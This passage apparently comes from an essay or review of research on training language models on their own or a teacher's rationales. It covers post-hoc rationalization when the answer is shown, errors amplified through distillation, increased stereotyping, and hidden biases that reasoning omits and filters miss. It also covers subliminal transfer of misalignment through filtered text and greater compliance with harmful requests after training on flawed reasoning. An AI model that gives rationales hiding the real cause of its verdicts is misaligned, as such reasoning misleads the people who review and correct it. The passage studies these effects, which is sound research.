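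The problem therefore comes from asking the model to justify the answer rather than from including the answer in the prompt. If so, most of the loss should disappear when the answer stays in the prompt and only the request changes. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison, and the table gives the students' scores on MATH-500.

| Teacher's prompt | Student's score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 95.1% | – |
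| Answer shown, with a request to reason toward it | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end ("derive-first") | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3% | 0.7 |

The teacher could see the answer in all of the last four rows, yet scores fell by anywhere from 0.7 to 16.2 points. Asking it to justify the answer accounts for about 15 of the 16 points. Seeing the answer may itself lower the score slightly more than the table suggests, because the two neutral versions used a different memory setting in training, and one answer-blind run with that setting scored 96.2%. Some drop is expected, since even a neutral instruction doesn't make a model sample exactly from p(*r* | *x*, *y*).

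The equation also shows that answer-blind filtering cannot repair flaws already present in the model's rationales. It avoids the distortion added by asking the model to justify a given answer, but the rationales that pass are still the model's own, including some that reach the right answer by luck, such as the argument that put a small dog in a tree. If a teacher's advice depends on a colleague's rank and its rationales never mention rank, filtering for the verdict "report it" will keep rationales with the same omission.

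### Where the damage sits in the text

Lee and colleagues compared the text of answer-blind and answer-conditioned rationales. They called a rationale answer-first if it stated the correct answer within the first fifth of its text. This was true of 26.6% of the answer-blind rationales and 47.4% of the answer-conditioned ones.

The students also learned to state their answers early. On test problems with no answer in the prompt, the answer-conditioned student stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of its output in 48.7% of cases, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. The gap was still 9.4 points on the 387 problems that both students and the original model solved, so easy problems don't explain it. Part of the gap comes from the answer-conditioned student's longer outputs, because a fifth of a longer output contains more text. When the researchers counted characters from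 the start instead, the gap on those problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

To see whether the early answers mattered, the researchers divided the 935 answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each set. The first scored 64.2% on MATH-500 and the second 86.2%. The two sets cover different problems, which might be unequally useful for training, so the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind rationales for the same problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%. The effect of the early answers, after allowing for the difference between the problems, is:

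(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points

The average over three training runs was 16.9 points. A developer could therefore remove much of the harm by discarding rationales that state the answer early. Some harm would remain, because the student trained on the late-answer set still scored 8.6 points below its answer-blind counterpart.

A smaller edit worked slightly better. The researchers deleted only the line that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text, from each of the 438 early-answer rationales. A student model trained on the edited rationales scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost.

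Stating an answer early is not always harmful. The answer-blind rationales for the same 438 problems also gave the answer in the first fifth of the text 48.9% of the time, and the student trained on them scored 94.0%. The difference is probably that an answer-blind teacher has to get the answer from the problem, while an answer-conditioned teacher can copy it from the prompt. A student that imitates this copying has no answer in its own prompt, so it can only guess. Xu, Qi and Xu found in *Preemptive Answer "Attacks" on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models reason significantly worse when they obtain an answer before they start, so an early guess may also damage the reasoning that follows it.

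### Other models, other tasks

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more reasoning models, each learning from its own rationales. The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger for models whose rate of stating the answer early rose more when the prompt contained it (a correlation of 0.96 across the eight models). They used this measure alone to predict a loss of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B before training it, and observed 17.6. A developer could screen a teacher the same way using a small sample of its rationales, although the evidence comes from only eight models. The researchers left out a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students scored under 5% accuracy.

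The damage also occurs when a model trains on another model's rationales. Training on answer-conditioned rationales from two unrelated teachers lowered Qwen3-8B's performance by 14.8 and 10.2 points. When Qwen3-8B was the teacher and a much smaller model the student, the average loss was 6.9 points, but this result is uncertain because the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0. In programming, where the "answer" was a reference solution and the filter was a set of tests, the loss was 9.5 points.

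Training on answer-conditioned rationales can still improve a model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 79.6% of MATH-500 before training, 82.4% after training on answer-conditioned rationales and 89.7% after training on answer-blind ones. A developer who compared only the first two figures would see an improvement but not that answer-blind rationales would have added another 7.3 points.

Lee and colleagues also tested STaR's mixture of unaided and hinted rationales. Adding the hinted ones lowered the score from 95.2% to 91.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 92.2% to 90.7% for the DeepSeek model. Hints had helped GPT-J in the original STaR experiment, but the two findings are compatible. GPT-J failed many questions, so the hints added a lot of material it could not otherwise have learned from. Qwen3-8B had less to gain from hints, and its reasoning was already better, so training on hinted rationales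 could do it more harm.

The answer-conditioned student showed no measurable loss on multiple-choice tests. It scored 54.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 54.8% for the answer-blind student, and 40.2% compared with 37.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format of the questions, which involve choosing between options and need little derivation. But both students had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that damage from mathematical rationales did not spread to multiple-choice questions. It does not show what would happen to a student trained on justifications for multiple-choice answers, which would be closer to the nurse's case, and none of these experiments used moral verdicts.

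### Measuring dependence on the answer

In ordinary conversation the "answer" may be a page of advice, so nobody can check a rationale by looking for the line that states it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took requests from a public chatbot comparison site and prepared a good response to each. They showed each pair to a model and asked for the reasoning that connects the request to the response. They then measured anchoring, which is how far the rationale depended on the response the model had seen.

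**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the response's distinctive words that also appear in the rationale. It excludes words already in the request and gives more weight to rare words.

**Trajectory anchoring** compares how uncertain a model is about the next token of the rationale with and without the response in view. Writing *H* for entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely, it is the average over the rationale of:

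*H*(next token | *x*, *r* so far) − *H*(next token | *x*, *y*, *r* so far)

If the next token is much easier to predict with the response than without it, the response probably influenced the text. The researchers measured this difference at five points in each rationale to save computing time.

**Probabilistic anchoring** is the proportion of the response's unpredictability that the rationale removes. With ℓ for the average log-probability of the response's tokens, it is:

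[ℓ(*y* | *x*, *r*) − ℓ(*y* | *x*)] / [−ℓ(*y* | *x*)]

For example, if the response averages 2 bits of surprise per token without the rationale and 1.5 bits with it, the rationale removes 0.5 of the 2 bits, for a score of 25%. Sound reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score is not in itself a fault.

A rationale can score low on one measure and high on another. A rationale for the nurse case that never used the word "report" would have low lexical anchoring, but its trajectory anchoring could still be high if the verdict in the prompt had led the model to write about the next shift instead of morale on the ward.

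Developers often try to prevent this by telling the teacher not to reveal the answer in its reasoning. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction and a stronger one that threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". On their scale, reasoning written without seeing the answer scores 0, and a typical method that shows the teacher the answer scores about 50. The plain instruction lowered lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. The threat made little further difference.

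Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on suppressed thoughts. People told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. Similarly, a model that must avoid an answer may have to keep track of that answer. The researchers did not look inside the model to test this analogy.

The increase is uncertain. In a second model, Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. With an earlier version of the measure, the increase under the plain instruction disappeared once the researchers calibrated the scores against answer-blind reasoning. The safer conclusion is that the instruction removed some of the answer's words without making the reasoning less dependent on the answer. A developer who searched the training data for those words would therefore underestimate that dependence.

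Lee and colleagues' derive-first instruction also held the answer back until the end, and it recovered nearly three quarters of the loss. The results may differ because the model has to solve the problem again under derive-first, whereas Peng and colleagues still asked it to explain a solution it already had. This fits the Bayes argument, since forbidding certain words doesn't remove the request to justify the answer.

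### Planning with a skeleton

Peng and colleagues' own remedy, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, has the teacher work in two stages:

1. The teacher reads the request and the response and writes a skeleton, a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of what to do. The description must leave out the result, so it says "calculate the ratio" and not "calculate 0.5".
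2. The teacher writes the full rationale by following the skeleton.

In the nurse example, the steps in a skeleton might be to identify who relies on the record, infer what a false entry would lead them to do, and weigh that against the colleague's request. The developer can also fine-tune a teacher to write in this format, which makes the teacher less likely to skip tags or put results in the skeleton.

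Prompting alone reduced trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 33.3 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.3 to 40.8. The next table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training on each kind of rationale. ArenaHard tests responses to difficult requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation.

| How the teacher wrote its rationales | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
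|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to explain | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Told to hide it, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, prompted | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The skeleton students did best on all three tests. But Qwen3-8B had scored 70.0 on AIME before this training, and even the skeleton method recovered less than a third of the points lost with the ordinary request. The visible response may not explain the whole drop. The training requests contained little competition mathematics, which may also have lowered the scores, and the comparison has no answer-blind student to separate the two effects.

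Peng and colleagues did include answer-blind rationales in a smaller test on ArenaHard. The student trained on them scored 45.2, the student trained on ordinary answer-shown rationales scored 44.0, and the two skeleton students scored 48.2 and 55.1. Writing rationales toward a known response therefore seems to lower scores far less on conversational tasks than in mathematics, though the students may also have trained on different responses.

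The skeleton has a weakness that matters for short verdicts. The teacher sees the answer in both stages, and Peng and colleagues bound what can leak through with an inequality. With *s* for the skeleton and *I* for mutual information, which counts how many bits one thing reveals about another, it reads:

*I*(*y*; *r* | *x*) ≤ *I*(*y*; *s* | *x*) + *I*(*y*; *r* | *x*, *s*)

The first term on the right is how much the skeleton reveals about the answer. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits, so the tags of a six-step skeleton carry at most 18, and the descriptions add more. This is little compared with a page of advice, but a choice between "report it" and "say nothing" is only one bit, and a skeleton could reveal the answer by listing the risks to the patient first. The second term is how much the full rationale reveals beyond the skeleton, and the method doesn't limit it.

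### Swapping in a wrong answer

Another way to test whether a teacher derives its answers is to give it a wrong answer. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Student, Many Teachers* while studying on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher and student can be the same model, with the correct answer added to the teacher's prompt.

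The researchers replaced the correct answer in that prompt with a randomly chosen wrong option and let the teacher write a full rationale. The rationale ended in the planted answer on 26 of 44 science questions (59.1%) and 25 of 40 biology questions (62.5%). A teacher that ignored the planted answer, got 60% of four-option questions right and spread its errors evenly would still choose that answer by mistake about 13% of the time. On those assumptions, planting the answer raised the rate more than fourfold. The samples are small, but the effect is too large to be chance. The researchers did not test mathematics questions.

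This weakens the case for trusting such a teacher when the answer is correct. If it can usually produce a rationale for a wrong option, producing one for the right option is poor evidence that its reasoning leads to that option. A developer could easily run the same test on the nurse case by telling the teacher that the correct verdict is "say nothing" and counting how often it produces a rationale for that verdict.

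As an alternative, Ma and colleagues trained a soft prompt, a sequence of learned numerical vectors placed before the question while the model's weights stay fixed. The soft-prompt teacher has no answer in its input, so the swap cannot affect it. Across four tasks, the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 21.2% before training, 22.6% after learning from the teacher given the answer, and 53.9% after learning from the soft-prompt teacher.

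Backward reasoning may not be the main reason for the gap. The teacher that saw the answer made nearly the same next-token predictions as the student, so the student had little to learn from it. The teacher with the soft prompt did not see the answer, but its prompt had been trained on worked examples. For biology and tool use, a larger model had written the reasoning in those examples after seeing the correct answers, and the biology student still improved from 32% to 62%.

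### Problems the model cannot solve unaided

When a model can solve the problem, the best remedy is to have it write the rationale without seeing the answer. This avoids the entire 16-point loss on MATH-500 and needs no extra components, but it produces no training data when every attempt fails. The neutral and derive-first instructions are the simplest substitutes, although Lee and colleagues measured them only on problems that the model could also solve without seeing the answer.

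Rationales written with the answer shown can be useful when the prompt already contains the facts needed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. A student trained only on its own correct rationales answered 42.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 51.0% when STaR-style hints were added for the questions it had failed. On a similar test that the student had not trained on, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 61.3%. The hints also let the student learn from questions it had failed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the answer. Still, a model given the passages can connect them to the answer without inventing a derivation.

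Their own method, REDIST, did better still, scoring 58.4% and 68.6%. A second model edits the student's drafts against the passages, seeing the correct answer only when a draft was wrong. An untrained copy of the student then reads each candidate rationale. The researchers keep the candidates that lead it to the correct answer and choose the one that makes that answer most probable.

REDIST thus selects for something close to high probabilistic anchoring, which Peng and colleagues try to reduce. A rationale can make its answer predictable by laying out the evidence or by giving the answer away, and the measure does not distinguish between them. In REDIST, the editor can check each step against the supplied passages. A developer who rewards predictability without such a check could select rationales that state their answer in the first line.

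## Amplification: when the student reasons worse than before

Training on rationales can make a student more accurate while its reasoning gets worse. Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline.

Suppose 10% of a teacher's rationales contain a false claim, and the student's rate falls from 30% before training to 20% afterwards. The student is now more reliable than it was, but less reliable than its teacher. A developer who has read the teacher's rationales and found them acceptable needs to compare the student with the teacher, because the student's rationales may not be as good. Only a comparison with the student before training can show that training did harm. Anyone who claims amplification therefore has to say which baseline they are using. In the first round of self-training, the teacher is the student before training, so the two comparisons are the same.

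### More right answers and more wrong steps

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used both baselines. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two rationales for each of 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the United States medical licensing exam. The researchers kept only the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, and tested it on 1,273 new questions.

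The training improved the student's results on the usual measures. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per question and took the most common one, accuracy rose by more than nine points. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. The researchers then split one rationale per question into steps and gave each step separately to another model, Kimi-K2.6, along with the question and the correct answer. They told Kimi to ignore the tone and judge whether the step contained a factual error. Two clinical experts also checked 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written them.

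| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps judged wrong by Kimi | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps judged wrong by the first expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps judged wrong by the second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

After training, the student reasoned worse than its teacher and worse than it had before. The experts found an increase of about 13 points, smaller than the one Kimi found, and other judging models found increases as low as 7.7 points, so the direction is more certain than the exact rates. Although the trained student wrote shorter rationales, its wrong steps per question rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 by Kimi's count.

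In one example, both versions of the student chose the correct option, but the trained student confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it when discussing another option. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% after training. A developer who trained another model on the student's rationales, keeping only those with correct answers, would therefore pass on many of these errors.

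Accuracy could rise because choosing among a few options needs only a small shift in probability. Training changed the student's majority answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer, so the student could move it into first place without learning all the medicine in the teacher's explanations.

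Some of the damage came from rationales that the teacher wrote with the answer shown, after failing to produce enough correct ones unaided. These made up only 870 of the 20,356 training rationales, or 4.3%. When Jiang and colleagues trained another student without them, the average increase in wrong steps per question on the first 500 test questions fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. The removed rationales also covered questions that the teacher found hard, so the visible answer may not be the only reason they did harm.

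The student's rationales became less sound after training, but by one test it did not seem to be choosing its answer earlier and then inventing support for it. The researchers interrupted the rationales at successive steps and measured the probability of each answer. Before any reasoning, the eventual answer had an average probability of 0.75 for the original student and 0.64 for the trained one. The trained student also settled on its answer slightly later.

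### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and other subjects. Accuracy here is based on one answer per question, and they used Kimi to judge the steps throughout.

| Student and test | Accuracy before and after | Wrong steps before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
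| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (another medical exam set) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The larger Qwen models also got worse, but by less. Mistral-7B improved on its own error rate before training, but half its steps were still wrong, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's, so it shows amplification only relative to the teacher. The improvement is uncertain because Kimi could not classify 14.9% of the trained model's steps, compared with 0.1% before training. If all those steps were wrong, there would be no improvement.

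In school science, the student already answered nearly everything correctly and the explanations were short. The share of wrong steps fell slightly, but it rose slightly when each question was weighted equally, so there was no clear change. In grade-school mathematics, the student ended up worse than both baselines, but the teacher's steps were already less reliable than the untrained student's (8.8% wrong). Jiang and colleagues therefore do not count this as a repeat of the medical result, where the student's reasoning got worse even though the teacher's was cleaner.

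They think the risk appears when a short answer is little evidence of whether the explanation is true, and when the student is capable enough to copy an expert's manner but lacks the knowledge behind each claim. A weaker model such as Mistral-7B still has so much to learn from the teacher that its reasoning can improve along with its answers. A student trained on rationales from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher, made errors in 41.1% of its steps. This teacher did less damage than the stronger one, but it also raised majority-vote accuracy less, to 78.8%.

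Moral questions seem to meet the first condition. Checking the verdict "report it" does not show whether the next shift will rely on the record or whether the hospital has another safeguard. A student could learn to reach that verdict more often while making more false claims about hospitals. But the audit included no moral questions, and each student in it was trained only once, so this remains an inference.

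### Stereotypes after distillation

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for defects other than factual errors by comparing reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned models, which had learned to follow requests but had no extra training in reasoning. To measure stereotyping, they sampled five responses to each of about 3,460 prompts and had a language model label the stereotyped ones. The table gives averages for the distilled models and their baselines.

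| Measure | Instruction-tuned baseline | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped responses, told to be biased but given no target group | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Private data leaked, after three examples of disclosure | 96.53% | 49.70% |
| Private data leaked, after three examples of refusal | 22.36% | 5.12% |
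| Short moral scenarios judged correctly | 59.14% | 52.49% |
| Short moral scenarios the model refused to judge | 0.52% | 32.00% |

Stereotyping roughly doubled under neutral instructions, while protection of private data improved and toxicity changed little. Accuracy fell on the moral scenarios, where the model only had to say whether an act was wrong. Some of that fall may be due to the model refusing much more often, not to worse judgment.

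Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. Their distilled students produced more stereotypes than the instruction-tuned baseline, but they did not measure how often the teachers produced them, so a student could have copied its teacher's rate or exceeded it. Models trained by reinforcement learning rather than distillation produced even more stereotypes, 14.40% under neutral instructions, so the cause may be training for reasoning more generally.

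Another possible cause is that the distillation data contain few examples relevant to ethics, so a small student uses its limited capacity for other things, as Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*. Kini and colleagues scored only final responses, so their results don't show whether the models' reasoning mentioned the stereotypes.

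### Bad reasoning with the right answer

In both of these studies, the training data differed from the student's own writing in many ways at once. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, isolated the style of reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini make two edited versions of long worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. One version added bad habits, such as justifying a guess after the fact, being vague or overconfident, and relying on familiar shortcuts. The control version removed any such habits. The editing instructions required both versions to keep the final answer unchanged.

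The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each version. They gave the models 300 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud and malware, and had GPT-4.1 rate how harmful each response was on a five-point scale. The table shows the change in the share of responses rated 3 or higher, compared with the same model before training.

| Model | Bad habits added | Bad habits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +22.2 points | −5.7 points |
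| Phi3.5-Mini | +21.3 | −6.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.7 | +0.3 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +21.1 | −2.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | +5.7 | −0.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +36.0 | +29.2 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | +4.6 | −0.7 |

All eight models complied with more harmful requests after training on the bad habits, and five complied with fewer after training on the clean solutions. But OLMo2-1B hardly changed either way, and Mixtral became much more compliant even with clean solutions, so most of its increase came from something other than the bad habits. Excluding Mixtral, average compliance rose 11.8 points after training on the bad habits and fell 2.1 points after training on the clean solutions.

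Yan and colleagues trained on careless mathematics but measured willingness to help with harmful requests, so the defect in the training text differed from the defect in behaviour. Their experiment shows that a flaw in rationales can affect behaviour far from the subject of training. The researchers suggest this may happen because refusal and mathematical ability share parts of the network. When they switched off the internal units most associated with refusal, mathematical accuracy fell as well. They did not report whether the students' later reasoning contained more of the planted habits, so the experiment doesn't show that those habits grew stronger.

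Training on careless moral rationales that pass a filter on their verdicts might also make a student easier to misuse. The effect would probably differ in size, because the researchers planted the habits on purpose and an ordinary teacher may show fewer of them.

### What repeated rounds could do

In self-training, a defect that survives one round enters the training data for the next. A small calculation, using figures invented for illustration, shows how much the filter then matters.

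Start with a training set in which 10% of the rationales are unsound. A student trained on it reproduces the unsound ones at the same rate and also spoils 5% of the sound ones, by introducing a false claim or a bad step. If *u* is the unsound share of the training set, the unsound share of the student's output is:

*v* = *u* + 0.05 × (1 − *u*)

If the filter is blind to soundness, it passes sound and unsound rationales equally often, and *v* becomes the next round's *u*. If it passes sound rationales twice as often as unsound ones, the next training set has the share:

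*v* / [*v* + 2 × (1 − *v*)]

| Training set | Filter blind to soundness | Filter that passes sound rationales twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| After round 1 | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| After round 2 | 18.8% | 6.6% |
| After round 3 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| After round 10 | 46.1% | 5.3% |

With the blind filter, the unsound share keeps rising towards 100%. With the better filter, it settles near 5.3%, where each round of filtering removes as much as the student adds. The student's unfiltered output is still 10% unsound at that point, so the filter stops the problem from growing but doesn't eliminate it.

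A filter that checks only the verdict could have this two-to-one advantage on yes-or-no questions. Sound rationales would need to reach the correct verdict every time and unsound ones half the time, as guesses do. But if the model already leans towards the verdict that the answer key calls correct, its unsound rationales will pass nearly as often as its sound ones. For a filter that passes sound rationales *k* times as often, the unsound share settles at:

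0.05 / [0.95 × (*k* − 1)]

The unsound share settles at about 26% when *k* is 1.2, and when *k* is below about 1.05 the filter is too weak to stop the rise. The medical audit allows a rough estimate of *k* for single steps. Half of the trained student's steps were wrong overall, compared with 40.5% in rationales that reached the correct answer. This implies that keeping only rationales with correct answers passes sound steps about 1.5 times as often as wrong ones. If *k* is 1.5, the unsound share would settle at about 10.5%, roughly where it began.

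The calculation assumes that every round adds new faults at a constant rate and that the student copies its training set exactly.

### Measured bias over repeated rounds

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) builds on a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training keeps amplifying a model's prior biases if its learning from examples approximates Bayesian inference. Some experiments also found that bias grew. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, over several rounds, a model recommended higher salaries for men and lower ones for women. However, every round mixed biased synthetic text into the training data, so the growth did not come from the model's existing bias alone.

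Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used no filter, which comes closer to the blind filter. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on human-written biographies, had it complete the openings of such biographies, and trained it on the results for five rounds. The gap in how well it recognised men and women with the same occupation rose from 13.18 to 19.38, and the changes followed existing associations, with nurses becoming more female and professors more male.

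Meanwhile, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. The researchers measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model's own writing is easier for it to predict. A developer watching only perplexity would have thought the model was getting better, even though its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 42.1% to 32.1%.

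The gap did not always grow from round to round. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted each round from the model trained on human text, the gap jumped to 17.51 after the first round but was only 17.92 after the fifth. When they kept training the same model and prompted it with three sample biographies instead of an opening, the gap peaked at 18.82 and then fell to 13.45. By then the model was scoring at chance on MMLU, so the smaller gap may only mean that it was failing more evenly.

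In a broader set of experiments, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that amplification is unusual. For *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, they trained models to show one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity, and then trained a series of successors, each on the previous model's output, much of which was advice on personal dilemmas. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it was at least 15 points higher on a 100-point scale than in the first trained model.

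When supervised fine-tuning restarted from the original model each time, traits mostly persisted or faded. In a version using free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. The conversational version produced few increases. When the researchers repeated four of them with new random seeds, most disappeared, although sycophancy grew again in 5 of 10 attempts. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one ended up writing little except emojis.

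Traits grew reliably under a different method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. In each round, the preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, and training continued from the latest weights. Each round therefore pushed the model further from the original. Restarting from the original model mostly stopped the growth.

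The blind-filter column therefore fits some cases in which the same model keeps training on its own output, but it overstates the build-up in most loops that restart from the original model. STaR restarts this way in every round, which should limit the build-up. A bias can still pass through the training text, as the jump in Proskurina and colleagues' first round shows. A trait can also last without growing, as one did for at least 20 rounds in one of Roe and colleagues' experiments.

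Some indirect evidence supports the column for the better filter. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested a STaR-style loop on tasks where a program could reliably check the output. The model improved in both rounds, but the second gain was smaller than the first, by about three quarters on easier tasks and nearly half on harder ones. This levelling off resembles the calculation, although the experiment measured task success rather than the soundness of rationales. It also relied on a dependable checker, which developers rarely have for moral rationales.

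## Laundering: when the real cause leaves the record

A trait that persists without growing, as most did in Roe and colleagues' experiments, is still a problem if nobody can find it in the training text. The argument that ordinary pipelines can launder a hidden cause, passing on its effect under acceptable reasons, has five premises, with *z* standing for the unstated factor, such as a colleague's rank:

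1. *z* changes the teacher's verdicts.
2. The teacher's rationales do not mention *z*.
3. The developer's filters check one rationale or verdict at a time, so they miss how the verdicts vary with *z*.
4. The student learns this variation from the records that pass.
5. The student's own rationales also omit *z*.

If the student failed to learn the variation, training would have removed the teacher's bias. If it learned the variation but mentioned rank in its rationales, the bias would remain, but readers could see it and object to it.

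There is good evidence that models have unstated influences of this kind. GPT-5.2's choices about the self-driving car, for example, did not fit the principle it cited. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such influences in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Its method proposes factors that might matter, tests whether they change the decisions, and discards any that appear in the model's reasoning more than 30% of the time. Some factors remained after every stage, which shows that unstated influences exist. The method can't measure how common they are, because it discards the influences that are often stated.

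### A 30-point gap in acceptable records

Suppose a developer gives a teacher model 2,000 cases like the nurse's, half about a junior colleague and half about a senior one. The teacher advises either reporting the colleague or having a private word, and it always cites patient safety. When it advises reporting, it writes that the next shift will rely on the record. When it advises a private word, it writes that this is the quickest way to get the record corrected before the next dose. The invented counts are:

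| Verdict | Junior colleague | Senior colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | 900 | 600 |
| Have a private word | 100 | 400 |
| Share reported | 90% | 60% |

A reviewer who reads these records one by one will probably approve them all, because each gives a relevant reason for a defensible verdict. Even a record that advises a private word with a surgeon instead of a report is weak evidence of bias. A teacher that ignored rank and advised reporting in 75% of all cases would advise a private word in 25% of senior cases. The biased teacher does so in 40%, which is only 1.6 times as often.

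Counting the verdicts by rank reveals the gap. With only 40 records for each rank, chance would typically shift the measured gap by about 9 points, so a 30-point gap would stand out. But the count can't show that rank caused the gap, because the senior colleagues might have had better excuses.

The developer can settle that by giving the teacher each case twice, changing only the colleague's rank. In 100 pairs, the teacher can be expected to advise reporting about 90 times when the colleague is junior and 60 times when the colleague is senior. The measure *D* from earlier is then 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Better excuses cannot explain the difference, because both versions contain the same excuse.

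Whether the gap reaches the student depends on the filter. If the answer key is "report it" for every case, the filter keeps 900 junior and 600 senior records, all advising reporting. The student then sees fewer senior cases but no difference in verdicts. If a judge model instead keeps every record with a sound rationale, all 2,000 may pass with the gap intact. This kind of filter suits moral dilemmas, because more than one verdict can be defensible. An answer key can also contain the gap itself, if whoever wrote it was lenient towards surgeons.

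### Learning the pattern

Ordinary fine-tuning encourages the student to learn the gap between junior and senior colleagues. A student that gives every colleague a 75% chance of being reported has an average loss of 0.81 bits per verdict on these records. One that gives junior colleagues 90% and senior colleagues 60% has an average loss of 0.72 bits. The average reduction per record is small, but it accumulates over the whole training set.

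If the rationale comes before the verdict, most of the gap arises in the choice of argument. The student learns to write about the next shift more often when the colleague is junior, and its verdict then follows from that argument.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The nurse's record at least includes rank, so someone can count verdicts by rank. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to it. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains, researchers first give the teacher a trait, for example with an instruction to love cats. They then collect its responses to unrelated requests, fine-tune a student on them, and ask the student about cats. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher preferred owls and wrote only sequences of numbers,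 yet the student came to prefer owls too.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the biased instruction appears only in the teacher's prompt, and the researchers remove visible traces of it from the responses. They fine-tune the student on those responses under an ordinary default prompt, without the instruction, and the student can still show the instructed trait.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made the teacher broadly misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or with reasoning that a judge model flagged as misaligned. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave some misaligned answers to unrelated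 questions.

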